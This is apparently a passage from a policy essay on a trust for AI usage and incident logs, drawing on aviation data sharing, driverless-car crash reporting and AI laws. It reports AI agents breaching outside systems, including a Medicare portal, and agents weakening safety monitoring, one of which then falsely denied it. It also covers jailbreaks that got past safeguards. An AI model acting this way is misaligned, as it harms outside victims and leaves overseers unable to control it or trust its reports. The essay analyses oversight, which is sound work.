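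The last step resembles coordinated disclosure, the way security researchers handle software flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, gives it a deadline, often 90 days, and then publishes the details. Without a deadline, the maker could leave the flaw unfixed and keep it secret indefinitely. Trustees should also give developers a deadline, and extend it only if an outside expert agrees that release would still be dangerous.

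| Hazardous content | Who can fix it | When trustees could release it |
|---|---|---|
| A request that gets past safeguards | The developer, and others whose models have the same weakness | After they have blocked it |
| An answer about weapons | Nobody | Never |
| A flaw in someone's software | The software's maker | After users have had time to install the fix |
| A description of monitoring | The developer, by changing the monitor | After the change |

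Developers can sometimes block a jailbreak quickly. Anthropic trained a new filter that stopped over 99% of attempts to use the Amazon researchers' method, and restored Fable 5 less than three weeks after withdrawing it. But Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a variation on a published method might still work. When an agent finds a flaw in another company's software, the trustees may be the only people who know that the company needs a warning. They could warn the company themselves or report the flaw to the clearinghouse for software flaws that a US executive order established in June.

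With these tiers, the fifth premise holds for published counts. It also holds, with some remaining risk, for filtered text that vetted researchers read on the trustees' computers. It fails for open publication of full logs, because no filter catches every dangerous record and a single missed record could do serious harm.

### The trust as a target

Even if the trustees never release a hazardous log, someone might steal one. A trust that held logs of the worst failures of several developers' AI systems would attract criminals and foreign intelligence services.

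In October, the security start-up Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for tasks such as sales and personnel. By Cathedral's account, they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and staff messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said the agents never reached its source code, its models, customers' conversations or Claude's responses. It also said it had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. The two companies still disagree about how serious the findings were.

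If Anthropic's account is right, keeping conversations separate from office systems worked. A trust could do the same, but it would use much the same office software and have far less money for security. Its office systems would also be more sensitive than most, because trustees' emails might discuss a newly found jailbreak or meeting minutes might describe an unfixed flaw. A thief could steal these without getting into the secure room.

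Leaving the hazardous records with the developer would avoid a second copy. The trustees' specialists would read them at the developer's offices, and the trust would store only counts and a digital fingerprint of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. The specialists could use the fingerprints to tell whether the developer had changed or deleted anything since their last visit. This arrangement is probably safer for answers about weapons, but it gives the developer more opportunity to obstruct the trustees. The trust should also hold copies of records that show the developer breaking the law.

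Deleting logs early protects them from theft as well as subpoenas, and developers already do some of this. In June Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days to detect attacks, and logging every time an employee looked at it. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company has since introduced a system for businesses that monitors for misuse without retaining data. Conversations monitored this way would never reach a trust. The trustees could still ask for counts of what the monitor found, but nobody could check those counts against the conversations.

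### Lay trustees and liability

Lay trustees, such as a retired judge or the head of a consumer group, could not tell whether a trace was dangerous by reading it. The dispute over Fable 5 suggests that experts find this hard too, since the US government treated the Amazon researchers' findings as grounds for export controls while Anthropic considered them routine.

Anthropic and several other companies are working on a common way to rate jailbreaks, and the draft has four criteria that would also suit logs. The criteria are how far the jailbreak takes someone beyond what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill and effort it takes to use, and how easily people could find it. Trustees would have to apply the last one differently. Because publishing a log makes it easy to find, they should rate each record as if it were already public.

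Specialists could rate the hazards and test whether weaker models give the same answer, as Anthropic did. The lay trustees would then decide how much risk to accept for a given public benefit, since security experts have no special authority on that question. The specialists should not work for the developer, because it might exaggerate a hazard to keep an embarrassing log secret or play it down to keep a product on sale.

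The law on trustees' liability is fairly lenient towards honest mistakes. English trustees who break the terms of a trust may have to make good its losses themselves, though the terms can excuse honest errors. If a criminal used a released log to injure someone outside the trust, the victim would usually have to sue for negligence, and courts are reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's crime. In 1997 a US appeals court allowed relatives of murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book, and trustees who release logs for research have no such intention.

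Merely holding the logs could also be illegal. In Britain it is a crime to possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless the holder has a reasonable excuse. Academic research counts as an excuse, which should cover logs studied in the secure room but perhaps not an archive that nobody is studying.

Trustees who feared being sued might withhold all the logs. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue that companies will probably need a safe harbour (legal protection) before they give researchers access to deployment data, because the data could expose them to lawsuits. Trustees would need similar protection, which could cover those who followed the five steps and took expert advice but leave reckless trustees liable.

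### A request for every flagged conversation

Suppose a university biosecurity researcher asks the trustees for every conversation that a developer's weapons filter has flagged. If the archive holds 100 million conversations and the filter flagged 0.05% of them, the request covers 50,000 conversations.

Suppose a researcher asks for every conversation that a filter has flagged as dangerous. Most would come from students, doctors and novelists, but the file would also bring together nearly all the dangerous material the filter had found. Even a trustworthy researcher could have a laptop stolen, so the trustees should refuse to hand over the file and ask what the study is trying to find out.

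From a random sample of 1,000 flagged conversations, the researcher could estimate how often the filter blocks legitimate science, to within about three percentage points. The trustees' specialists would first remove any conversations that contain dangerous answers and tell the researcher how many they had removed.

A researcher studying what the filter misses needs to look among the 99.95 million conversations it did not flag, and could write a search program for the trustees to run in the secure room.

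If the researcher instead wants to know whether the dangerous answers would work, the study needs the worst material. *BioTIER* (2026), which sorts biology questions by risk, recommends giving verified scientists access to some hazardous content if their institution supervises them, and keeping the most dangerous content from almost everyone. It also points out that nobody has systematically set up a way to verify users for AI biosecurity, so the trustees would have to check the researcher's identity, employer and past work themselves.

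If the researcher passed, they could read the less dangerous answers in the secure room with a second specialist present. The trustees' own specialists could grade the most dangerous answers by the researcher's method and give the researcher only the grades. The researcher could reasonably object to relying on someone else's judgement, so a second team should grade the same answers without seeing the first team's results.

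## Incident records and the lessons of aviation and driverless cars

The person who writes an incident log may have to describe a mistake by their employer, and a lawyer could later use that account in court. The mobility trusts are a poor guide to incident logs because recording a bike trip didn't require anyone to do this. Transport safety regulators have more relevant experience. In the United States, airlines share their close calls in confidence, while companies with driverless cars must report crashes under their names.

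### Why incident logs need different rules

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, 2026. Each of these cases matters on its own, whereas Seattle's bike trips were useful only in bulk. Minimum group sizes and synthetic data protected the cyclists, but they would make the incident records useless, because an engineer who wants to know why an agent deleted a customer's database has to study the actual deletion.

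An incident log also concerns one company. People who read about an AI failure need to know which model failed, if only to tell whether they are using it, whereas a map of bike trips is useful without the companies' names.

The biggest difference is liability. If a firm sues over deleted customer records, the probable cause given in the developer's log could be the best evidence in the case. Lawyers may therefore advise the developer's engineers to write as little as possible. A trust that didn't deal with this problem might receive only vague incident logs.

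### How airlines share close calls

In 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, and the airline industry set up a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, or ASIAS. McCollum, in *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, explains that accidents had become less frequent, so safety teams needed another way to find hazards. The programme works in five steps:

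1. An airline collects measurements from its planes' flight recorders, along with reports that its crews write about their own mistakes and close calls.
2. It shares both with MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. The airline still owns the data, and other members can't look at it.
3. MITRE removes the names of the people and the airline, and combines the records with others, such as radar tracks and weather reports.
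4. Its analysts look for hazards that affect more than one operator.
5. Members see the pooled results and can compare themselves with the average. Joint teams from government and industry propose fixes, which airlines adopt voluntarily.

Early in 2024, a business jet operator told MITRE that its pilots kept getting warnings to pull up as they approached Henderson Executive Airport, near Las Vegas, and wanted to know whether other operators had the same problem. McCollum describes in *Touchdown* how MITRE's analysts checked the pooled data and found within a couple of days that they did. The Super Bowl was about to bring in many pilots who had never used that approach, so MITRE and the FAA wrote a fact sheet that described the danger without identifying the operators whose flights had revealed it. After ASIAS's leaders from government and industry approved the fact sheet, the FAA put it on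 its website for pilots flying to the game.

Another finding changed how planes land at Denver. On the approach to two parallel runways, planes came close enough to set off collision warnings that require pilots to climb or descend. ASIAS analysed the risk for a team from the FAA and industry, and in 2022 this led to a new approach to one of the runways, angled 3° from the runway's line (ASIAS). Five nautical miles out, that angle puts a plane about 1,600 feet further from planes approaching the other runway. The effort took a decade, so shared data doesn't guarantee a quick fix.

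ASIAS now lists nearly 300 members, including 45 commercial airlines as well as helicopter operators, manufacturers and universities. By 2022 its airlines accounted for more than 99% of US airline operations. Since 2024 the programme has been part of the United States Aerospace Safety Team, which reviews ASIAS analyses and is responsible for protecting members' trust.

In its guiding principles, ASIAS promises to use members' information only to address system-wide safety problems, and never to punish anyone. Federal law supports part of that promise. The U.S. Code forbids the FAA to release voluntary safety data, or ASIAS studies based on it, to the public unless everything likely to identify the people or companies that supplied the data has been removed. A 1996 provision, the U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily submitted information*, also bars disclosure that would discourage people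 from submitting information. But these laws restrict government agencies, not courts. In 2008 a federal court in Kentucky made an airline hand over its crews' confidential reports to people suing over a crash.

The raw data stays closed to the public, and even accident investigators need permission to use it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, made an agreement with ASIAS in 2012. *Sharing the Wealth* (Rosenkrans, 2013) reports that the board that ran ASIAS, with members from government and industry, made the final decision on whether the NTSB could publish what it learned. If a plane ran off a runway because its crew had reacted slowly, the NTSB could not use ASIAS data to compare that crew with the industry norm. If ice had blocked a plane's fuel system, the NTSB probably could publish a comparison with other airlines' experience,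 because that would describe equipment rather than a single crew or airline.

Under the same rule, someone investigating a death linked to a chatbot could not publish whether its developer's model gives dangerous advice more often than other models do, although that comparison would be one of the main reasons to have a log trust. ASIAS is also far from a data trust in which trustees decide alone. MITRE is independent of the airlines, but representatives of the industry that supplies the data help decide what leaves the programme. AI developers with seats on such a board could keep one another's failures private.

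### What the confidential system achieved and missed

ASIAS credits itself with more than 150 studies and 24 sets of safety measures that the industry adopted. These figures don't show how many accidents the programme prevented. The 83% fall in the risk of fatal airline accidents that its supporters often mention happened in the decade before ASIAS began.

The evidence that companies trust the programme is better. Business Aviation Insider's *Sharing Aviation Safety Data Is a Good Thing* (2017) reports that in its first ten years ASIAS had no known security breach, its data led to no enforcement case, and no airline stopped taking part over security or privacy. The magazine belongs to a trade association that was encouraging its members to join, but airlines could easily have contradicted the claim that none had left for those reasons.

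On January 29, 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) describes what safety databases had contained before the crash. Crews and controllers had filed an average of more than 18 reports a year about close calls between planes and helicopters near the airport. One FAA system had recorded planes and helicopters within 500 feet of each other 5.6 times a month since 2018, or roughly 480 times. On the helicopter route involved in the crash, 49% of helicopters had exceeded the altitude limit at least once.

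Few of the people who could have acted on these records knew about them. Some of the systems were not used to track close encounters, and there was no standard definition of one, so estimates of their frequency conflicted. The army's safety system showed no near misses. The NTSB (2026) listed a "lack of proactive data sharing and analysis" among the safety failures it found. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash* reports that even after the crash, the FAA's air traffic organisation declined to give investigators more detailed data because it was worried about duplicating work.

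No one had a clear duty to look for this danger and act on it. That was probably a bigger problem than airlines' confidentiality, because much of the data belonged to the FAA itself. A trust could fail in the same way if it received hundreds of incident logs from developers who each defined "incident" differently, and its trustees had a duty to store the logs but no duty to read them.

### How driverless-car companies report crashes

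Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required certain companies to report crashes under a standing general order. The order covers vehicles that drive themselves and vehicles that steer, brake and accelerate while a human driver watches the road. A company must report a crash if it was serious enough and the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand.

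NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report a crash in which someone died or was taken to hospital, an airbag went off, or a pedestrian or cyclist was hit. For self-driving vehicles, the five-day rule also applies if a vehicle had to be towed, and companies have until the middle of the next month to report many lesser crashes. The time limit runs from when the company hears of the crash from any source, such as a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't checked the facts. The fine for late or false reports can reach $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

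These rules took effect in June 2025 and are looser than the old ones. NHTSA dropped a one-day deadline, stopped asking for monthly reports from companies with nothing to report, and exempted many crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage. It estimates that complying with the new rules takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. In May 2026, NHTSA rejected requests for further changes and said it planned to turn the order into a permanent regulation (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). The order now names 106 companies.

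Anyone can download the reports from NHTSA's web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which the agency updates monthly. The reports name the company and describe the vehicle, the road and the crash, but leave out personal details and exact dates. Companies can claim confidentiality for only three items: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

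The last exception matters because the written account is often the most useful part. For most of a year, Tesla blacked out every account of its driverless taxis' crashes, arguing that competitors could use them to judge its progress. All other operators of self-driving cars published theirs. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* describes the accounts Tesla released in 2026. In six of the 17 crashes, the Tesla was standing still when something hit it. In two others, a remote human operator had taken over and driven the car into a fence or a barricade. So the redactions made Tesla's automation look worse than it was and hid a problem with its human backup. As with Waymo's stalled cars, the company's later decision to publish makes its original argument for secrecy hard to take seriously.

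The reports also lack mileage, which makes it hard to compare companies. If company A reports 60 crashes in 30 million miles and company B reports 20 in 2 million, A has three times as many crashes but only a fifth of B's crash rate. A company with better sensors may also report more crashes because it detects more of them. AI incident reports would be similarly hard to compare. A log trust could be especially useful here because, if it held telemetry as well as incident logs, the trustees could publish a rate, such as one unauthorised login for every 2 million agent runs.

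NHTSA has refused to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies, and it doesn't have each report independently verified. It looks for unreported crashes in police reports, news stories and customer complaints. Crashes are hard to hide from those sources because they leave damaged cars and witnesses.

The same agency also takes part in a confidential scheme. In 2018 it and several carmakers agreed to try pooling safety data through MITRE, in an arrangement modeled on ASIAS, to study how well features such as automatic braking work (MITRE). A regulator can therefore demand named crash reports and still support confidential sharing of other data.

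### What AI laws require developers to report

The new AI laws require prompt reports, like NHTSA's order, but most of what developers report stays private.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in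 damage, from a single incident. The public can't request these reports, but from 2027 the office must publish an annual summary with the developers' names removed.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, but kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and publish its own annual reports. A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million.

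The EU's AI Act has two sets of rules for reporting serious incidents. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must tell the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice suggests deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Makers of high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, will have to report to national regulators, usually within 15 days. That duty depends on the rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed to December 2027 and August 2028. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader than California's and includes serious harm to one person's health or to property, as well as breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

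| | Deadline | Who receives reports | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIAS | None, because sharing is voluntary | MITRE | Warnings and findings without operators' names |
| NHTSA's order | Five days, or the middle of the next month | NHTSA | Monthly data that names the company |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | California's Office of Emergency Services | Annual summary without names, from 2027 |
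| RAISE Act | 72 hours | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Annual reports by that office |
| EU rules for the most capable models | "Without undue delay" | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | No routine publication of reports |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Usually 15 days | National regulators | No routine publication of reports |

So AI developers have to report under threat of punishment, as carmakers do, but the public gets about as little information as it does from ASIAS. This combination is odd because ASIAS keeps members' data secret so that they will volunteer it, and that reason hardly applies to mandatory reports. Secrecy may still be necessary for an incident that reveals a way past a model's safeguards, but only until the developer has fixed the weakness.

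### OpenAI's cases and the Medicare breach

None of these laws makes a developer publish its incidents, so OpenAI went beyond them when it published its 19 cases. The cases are useful evidence that a developer can describe failures under its own name without any promise of protection. But OpenAI chose which cases to include, and readers can't tell what share of its incidents they represent.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

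SB 53 would probably not have required a report, because the breach had minor effects, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Any report would have gone to an emergency office in California. The EU's rules were not written for a breach in Australia, and New York's law was not yet in force. Data-protection laws often require an organisation to notify people when someone breaches its systems, but it can't do so until it knows about the breach.

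How much a trust would have helped depends on when OpenAI's staff recognised what had happened. If they knew in June, a contract could have obliged the company to tell the trustees within 72 hours about any unauthorised access to an outside system, however small the damage. The trustees would then have told the Australian government, which would have had at least two more months to look for other intrusions and close the gap that let the agent in.

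If nobody at OpenAI had noticed the breach, its incident logs would have contained nothing about it, and the trustees could have found it only by searching the agents' traces. With 10 million agent runs a week, a search program that wrongly flagged one run in 10,000 would produce 1,000 false alarms a week, which would occupy ten people if each checked 20 a day. A trust could do this, but it would need far more staff than one that waited for reports.

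A trust that copied ASIAS too closely might not have disclosed the break-in even if it had known about it. ASIAS's leaders approve what it releases, and its methods are better suited to hazards that affect many operators, such as a dangerous approach to an airport, than to a single break-in with an identifiable victim. A log trust would need a firm exception to confidentiality that let trustees warn a victim immediately without asking any developer.

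Pooling would still have had one advantage over separate reports. Claude also got into outside systems during Anthropic's tests. Trustees who held both companies' logs could have seen that agents from different developers were entering systems without permission, and asked other developers to check for the same behavior.

In October, ABC News reported on two further OpenAI cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, so a developer that considers the behaviour benign has no duty to report it, and the state may never learn of the case. Trustees could have their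 own specialists read the trace and reach their own conclusion.

These cases also show why trustees should not rely on an agent's own account, or on logs that the agent can change. The developer's systems could send the trustees an automatic message every few minutes to confirm that monitoring was working. If an agent switched the monitoring off, the trustees would see the messages stop, whatever the agent said.

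### Whether developers should have protection from punishment

ASIAS offers members anonymity and a promise not to punish them. Anonymity would do little to protect AI developers. A random guess at which of 45 airlines was involved in an incident is right about 2% of the time. With five AI developers, a guess would be right 20% of the time, and each developer could rule itself out. People would do much better than guess, because the log might mention a feature that only one product has. An AI incident log that met the legal test for de-identified aviation data would often be too vague to be useful.

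However, ASIAS itself started with only four airlines agreeing to share data in 2007, according to MITRE, or seven according to the programme's own history. Removing names can't have hidden much among so few companies, yet they joined and stayed. They probably relied more on the limits on how others could use the data. A trust could offer AI developers similar limits, even though everyone involved might know whose incident they were discussing.

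Getting AI incidents reported may require promises of leniency, even though carmakers file thousands of reports a year under NHTSA's order without them. A carmaker that hides a crash runs a high risk that the police or an injured passenger will expose it. But an AI agent's break-in may leave no witnesses, and Australia's government evidently did not discover the Medicare breach on its own for months.

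If reporting an incident would cost a developer $10 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and getting caught hiding it would cost $50 million, hiding it has a lower expected cost whenever the chance of getting caught is below 20%. Adding New York's maximum fine for a first violation to the cost of getting caught would lower that threshold only to 19.6%. If protection cut the cost of reporting to $4 million, the threshold would fall to 8%. These figures are invented, but a developer's lawyers could make the same comparison with real ones.

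Protecting incident reports can also harm other people. If a chatbot's advice injured someone, a promise not to use the developer's report in court could deprive the victim of the best evidence. Airlines don't get that kind of immunity after a crash. The NTSB investigates and publishes a report that names the airline, while ASIAS deals mainly with earlier close calls.

AI needs a similar division. When an incident harms outsiders or breaches their systems, the developer should report it by name, and the trustees should tell the victims at once and the public as soon as it is safe. The Medicare breach belongs in this group even if the damage was small. If an agent tries to enter an outside system and the developer's own safeguards stop it, nobody outside has a claim, and the trustees could reasonably agree not to pass the log to regulators or litigants. A court could still demand the log,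 as the Kentucky case shows, unless legislators gave such logs stronger protection than airline crews' reports have.

The protection should cover the log but not the facts it records. A regulator that learned of the same near miss from another source could still act on it. A developer should also lose the protection if it reported late, left out something important or ignored the same weakness after an earlier warning. Otherwise it could avoid responsibility for a known danger just by reporting it.

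The case for protecting employees is much stronger. Many of the most useful reports in ASIAS come from pilots who admit their own mistakes, and an AI developer's engineers are often the first to see that something has gone wrong. Engineers could lose their careers, and they can't absorb a lawsuit as a company can. Removing names from an incident log does very little to hide the developer, but it can hide an engineer among thousands of colleagues. Trustees could accept reports directly from engineers and check them against the traces, so that a manager could not hide an incident from them by choosing not to log it.

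## How developers could be brought to supply logs, and the alternatives to a trust

The argument's sixth premise is that law, money or self-interest can get developers to supply the data. Trustees have no power to collect it themselves. Seattle's bike companies supplied trip records because they needed a permit from the city, but a developer needs no such permit to put a chatbot online.

Supplying logs is mostly against developers' interests. CDT (2024), an American digital rights non-profit, points out that usage data might reveal people using a company's product for unsavoury purposes.

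### Four ways to obtain the logs

A law could require developers to deposit their logs with a trust. No country appears to have such a law, although some laws cover some of the same information. Incident-reporting laws require companies to report serious failures. The EU's AI Act has rules, now postponed, that will require companies that build high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months and show them to regulators on request. These rules don't cover ordinary chats, and the logs stay with the company.

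The closest precedent for compulsory bulk sharing is in web search. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, requires Google to give rival search engines anonymous data about what people search for and click on. Tech Policy Press published a complaint that Google removes too many distinctive queries for the data to be useful. An expert witness for the US Justice Department described the approach as what "one would use if you didn't want to release high utility data". Olejnik, in *The European Commission is turning Google Search into a privacy and national-security risk*, makes the opposite complaint, that a Commission plan to make Google stream the data automatically would expose people's searches to companies they know nothing about.

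Both complaints would apply to AI logs. Developers that anonymised their own logs could remove the rare failures. A law requiring developers to send full logs to many recipients would expose users. Sending the full logs to one set of trustees, who then anonymised them, would avoid the first problem and reduce the second. The trustees would still not receive conversations that the developer never stored, or anything from models that people download and run on their own computers.

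Governments could also refuse to buy AI from developers that do not deposit their logs with a trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar condition for safety audits, with the strongest requirements in areas such as health and defence. A deposit requirement is easiest to justify for the government's own use. A health ministry that bought an assistant for its nurses could reasonably ask for their conversations to go to the trustees, but it would have much less reason to demand the conversations of the developer's private users. The trust would therefore miss most private users, as well as developers that chose to forgo government contracts.

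A third possibility is to offer developers legal protection in return for depositing their logs. Strauss and colleagues want such protection for companies that open their deployment data, and Brundage and colleagues want it for auditors and safety researchers, but neither proposal is law. If deposit were voluntary, a developer would probably withhold the logs of any failure it thought nobody would discover. The protection should therefore depend on depositing all logs, and the trustees could use test conversations to check that nothing is missing.

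Users can already donate their conversations without the developer's help. Fishkin (2026), in *We Analyzed 118,000 ChatGPT Prompts from 12,000+ Users to Answer*, used prompts from people who had let a company called Verso connect to their accounts. Donations leave out the developer's internal records and most business use.

Only a legal duty could make a developer supply most of its records. The sixth premise therefore holds today for small parts of the record, and will hold for the rest only if legislators impose that duty.

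### What companies publish about usage

Three developers already publish figures on how people use their products. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) contains tables on ChatGPT that anyone may reuse and a data dictionary that explains the method.

Anthropic's Economic Index covers coding agents and some business use as well as chats. In June Anthropic (2026) switched from week-long samples to continuous ones, which revealed daily patterns. For example, tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Anthropic also linked about 9,700 people's usage to their survey answers. Those who delegated the most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects. But women made up only 12% of this group, and Anthropic left out people with fewer than five sessions, so the finding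 may not apply to workers in general.

*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April. It grouped similar conversations in much the same way as Anthropic's Clio, dropped any group with fewer than ten users, and matched the rest to official lists of jobs and daily activities. Government services and civic obligations came up almost twenty times as often as the time people spend on them would suggest.

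These publications cover ordinary use well, and a trust that reproduced them would waste its money. But the companies chose the questions, most of which concern work and the economy. None of the main findings covers how often the models gave wrong or dangerous answers. Marsh (2026), in *We Need Google Trends for AI*, objects that the companies still control what they disclose. He quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote about companies' safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

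Outsiders can't check the results properly either. Iscenko and colleagues found no evidence that AI is about to displace white-collar workers on a massive scale. They caution that this result is early, but it also suits Google, and only a small team has access to the final data. Readers of OpenAI's tables likewise have to trust how the company classified the messages.

Comparing companies is just as difficult. Iscenko and colleagues classify 14% of conversations with Google's chat products as work. Anthropic classifies around 35% of weekday conversations in its chat products as personal, which leaves about 65% for work and coursework. Because nobody holds both sets of conversations, nobody can tell whether Claude's users are far more likely to use it for work or the companies define work differently.

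### What donated conversations can show

Researchers can use the WildChat collection of Zhao and colleagues to answer questions they choose themselves, and they can redo the counts. Its main problem is its age. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, the first million conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and mostly involve GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which are now long out of date.

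WildChat's users were also unusual. They needed no account and faced looser limits than ordinary ChatGPT users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests these conditions may have attracted people with low incomes, people in countries that ban ChatGPT, and people who wanted to test the model with explicit or forbidden requests. Heavy users are more dominant in WildChat than in a random sample of conversations with Microsoft's Copilot.

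*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, had two further problems with WildChat's larger release of 4.8 million conversations. WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled internet address, so a whole university could look like one person, and someone who chats at home and at work could look like two. The number of daily conversations also jumps so sharply in the later data that the study excludes everything from September 2024 onwards. Its other source, Copilot's logs, identifies users much more reliably, but Microsoft's data can't be made public, so other researchers can repeat the analysis only on WildChat.

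A research panel can provide newer data. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* uses a year of ChatGPT conversations, up to June 2026, from a panel of 73,852 people in the United States. The conversations let the researchers study whether people check what ChatGPT tells them about politics, which OpenAI's tables don't cover. Users asked for evidence in only 0.22% of political conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36%.

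The Rutgers figures also depend heavily on definitions. When a model picked one main subject for each conversation, health accounted for 10%. When a classifier looked for health in every conversation and included emotional support, the share rose to 22%. A company that wanted to play down medical use could truthfully publish the lower figure. Rutgers publishes only totals, so outsiders can't recount its results as they can with WildChat.

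### Counting election prompts in Germany

In 2024 AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, tested how chatbots answered questions about elections in three German states. Marsh, who worked on the study, explains that the researchers also needed to know what voters were asking, because the number of wrong answers depends on how many people ask each question. If 20 people ask a question that a chatbot gets wrong half the time, it gives 10 wrong answers. If two million people ask a question that it gets wrong 1% of the time, it gives 20,000.

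The researchers asked Microsoft, Google and OpenAI how often people used certain election terms in their prompts. They modelled the request on Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act, which was not yet fully in operation, so they had to rely on the companies' goodwill.

Microsoft supplied monthly counts for a few specific keywords, plus some figures for four-day periods around the elections. The counts rose from between 2,000 and 4,000 prompts per state in August to over 6,000 in September. Saxony has about 3.3 million eligible voters, so 6,000 prompts is about one for every 550 voters. That could mean few voters asked Copilot about the election, or that the keywords missed most of those who did.

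The monthly counts also fit the election dates poorly. Saxony and Thuringia voted on September 1, so their September figures covered both election day and the weeks of argument afterward about who would govern. The researchers couldn't see what people had asked about each topic, and they couldn't refine their request after seeing the first results. When they made a similar request for the 2025 federal election, they learned that many more prompts mentioned the far-right AfD than any other party, but those prompts could have come from supporters, opponents or students doing homework.

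Marsh still considers this better than the discussions with Google. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports that the research substantially improved Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German, but that barriers to data access greatly restricted work on other chatbots.

### What researchers can demand under EU law

Article 40(4) now gives researchers a legal right to data, so they don't have to rely on companies' goodwill. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks the researcher's independence, funding and security and then requires the company to provide the data. The researcher chooses the question, which must concern systemic risks in the EU. Another vetted researcher can request the same data to check the answer. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to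 study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

The right applies only to services the Commission has designated, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT is the first chatbot to be designated (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*), and its new duties apply from January 2027.

It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the right will cover beyond the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging service. If regulators take the same view of ChatGPT, researchers could get data about searches for a polling station, but not about the tenant who asked whether she could stop paying rent.

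Each request also has to serve a particular research project, so nobody can use Article 40 to build a general archive. That makes it poorly suited to what CDT calls the "unknown unknown" problem, in which officials can't investigate a harm because they don't know it exists.

### A Google Trends for AI

Marsh proposes a public tool modelled on Google Trends, which shows how interest in a search term changes over time and differs between places. With an AI version, AlgorithmWatch could have typed in "postal vote", seen how often the term appeared in prompts from Saxony each day, and then tried "polling station" without asking Microsoft again. Anyone could run their own searches, including journalists and local officials who would never qualify as vetted researchers.

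The tool would share some weaknesses with Google Trends. Google adds random noise to protect privacy, and warns that results for rare searches sometimes reflect this noise instead of real interest. Keywords are also less useful for conversations than for searches, because someone might ask "I moved last month, so where do I go on Sunday?" without mentioning an election. The tool would only count questions, so researchers would still have to test the chatbot themselves to find wrong answers.

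Advertising might give developers a reason to build a tool that shows how often people ask about a topic. Fishkin notes that Google and Bing reveal search volumes through their advertising products, while AI assistants offer nothing similar. OpenAI has announced that advertisers will be able to place ads in ChatGPT across Europe, and they will want to know what people ask about. But a tool for advertisers would probably cover products such as running shoes better than diseases such as syphilis.

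### Audits and telemetry feeds

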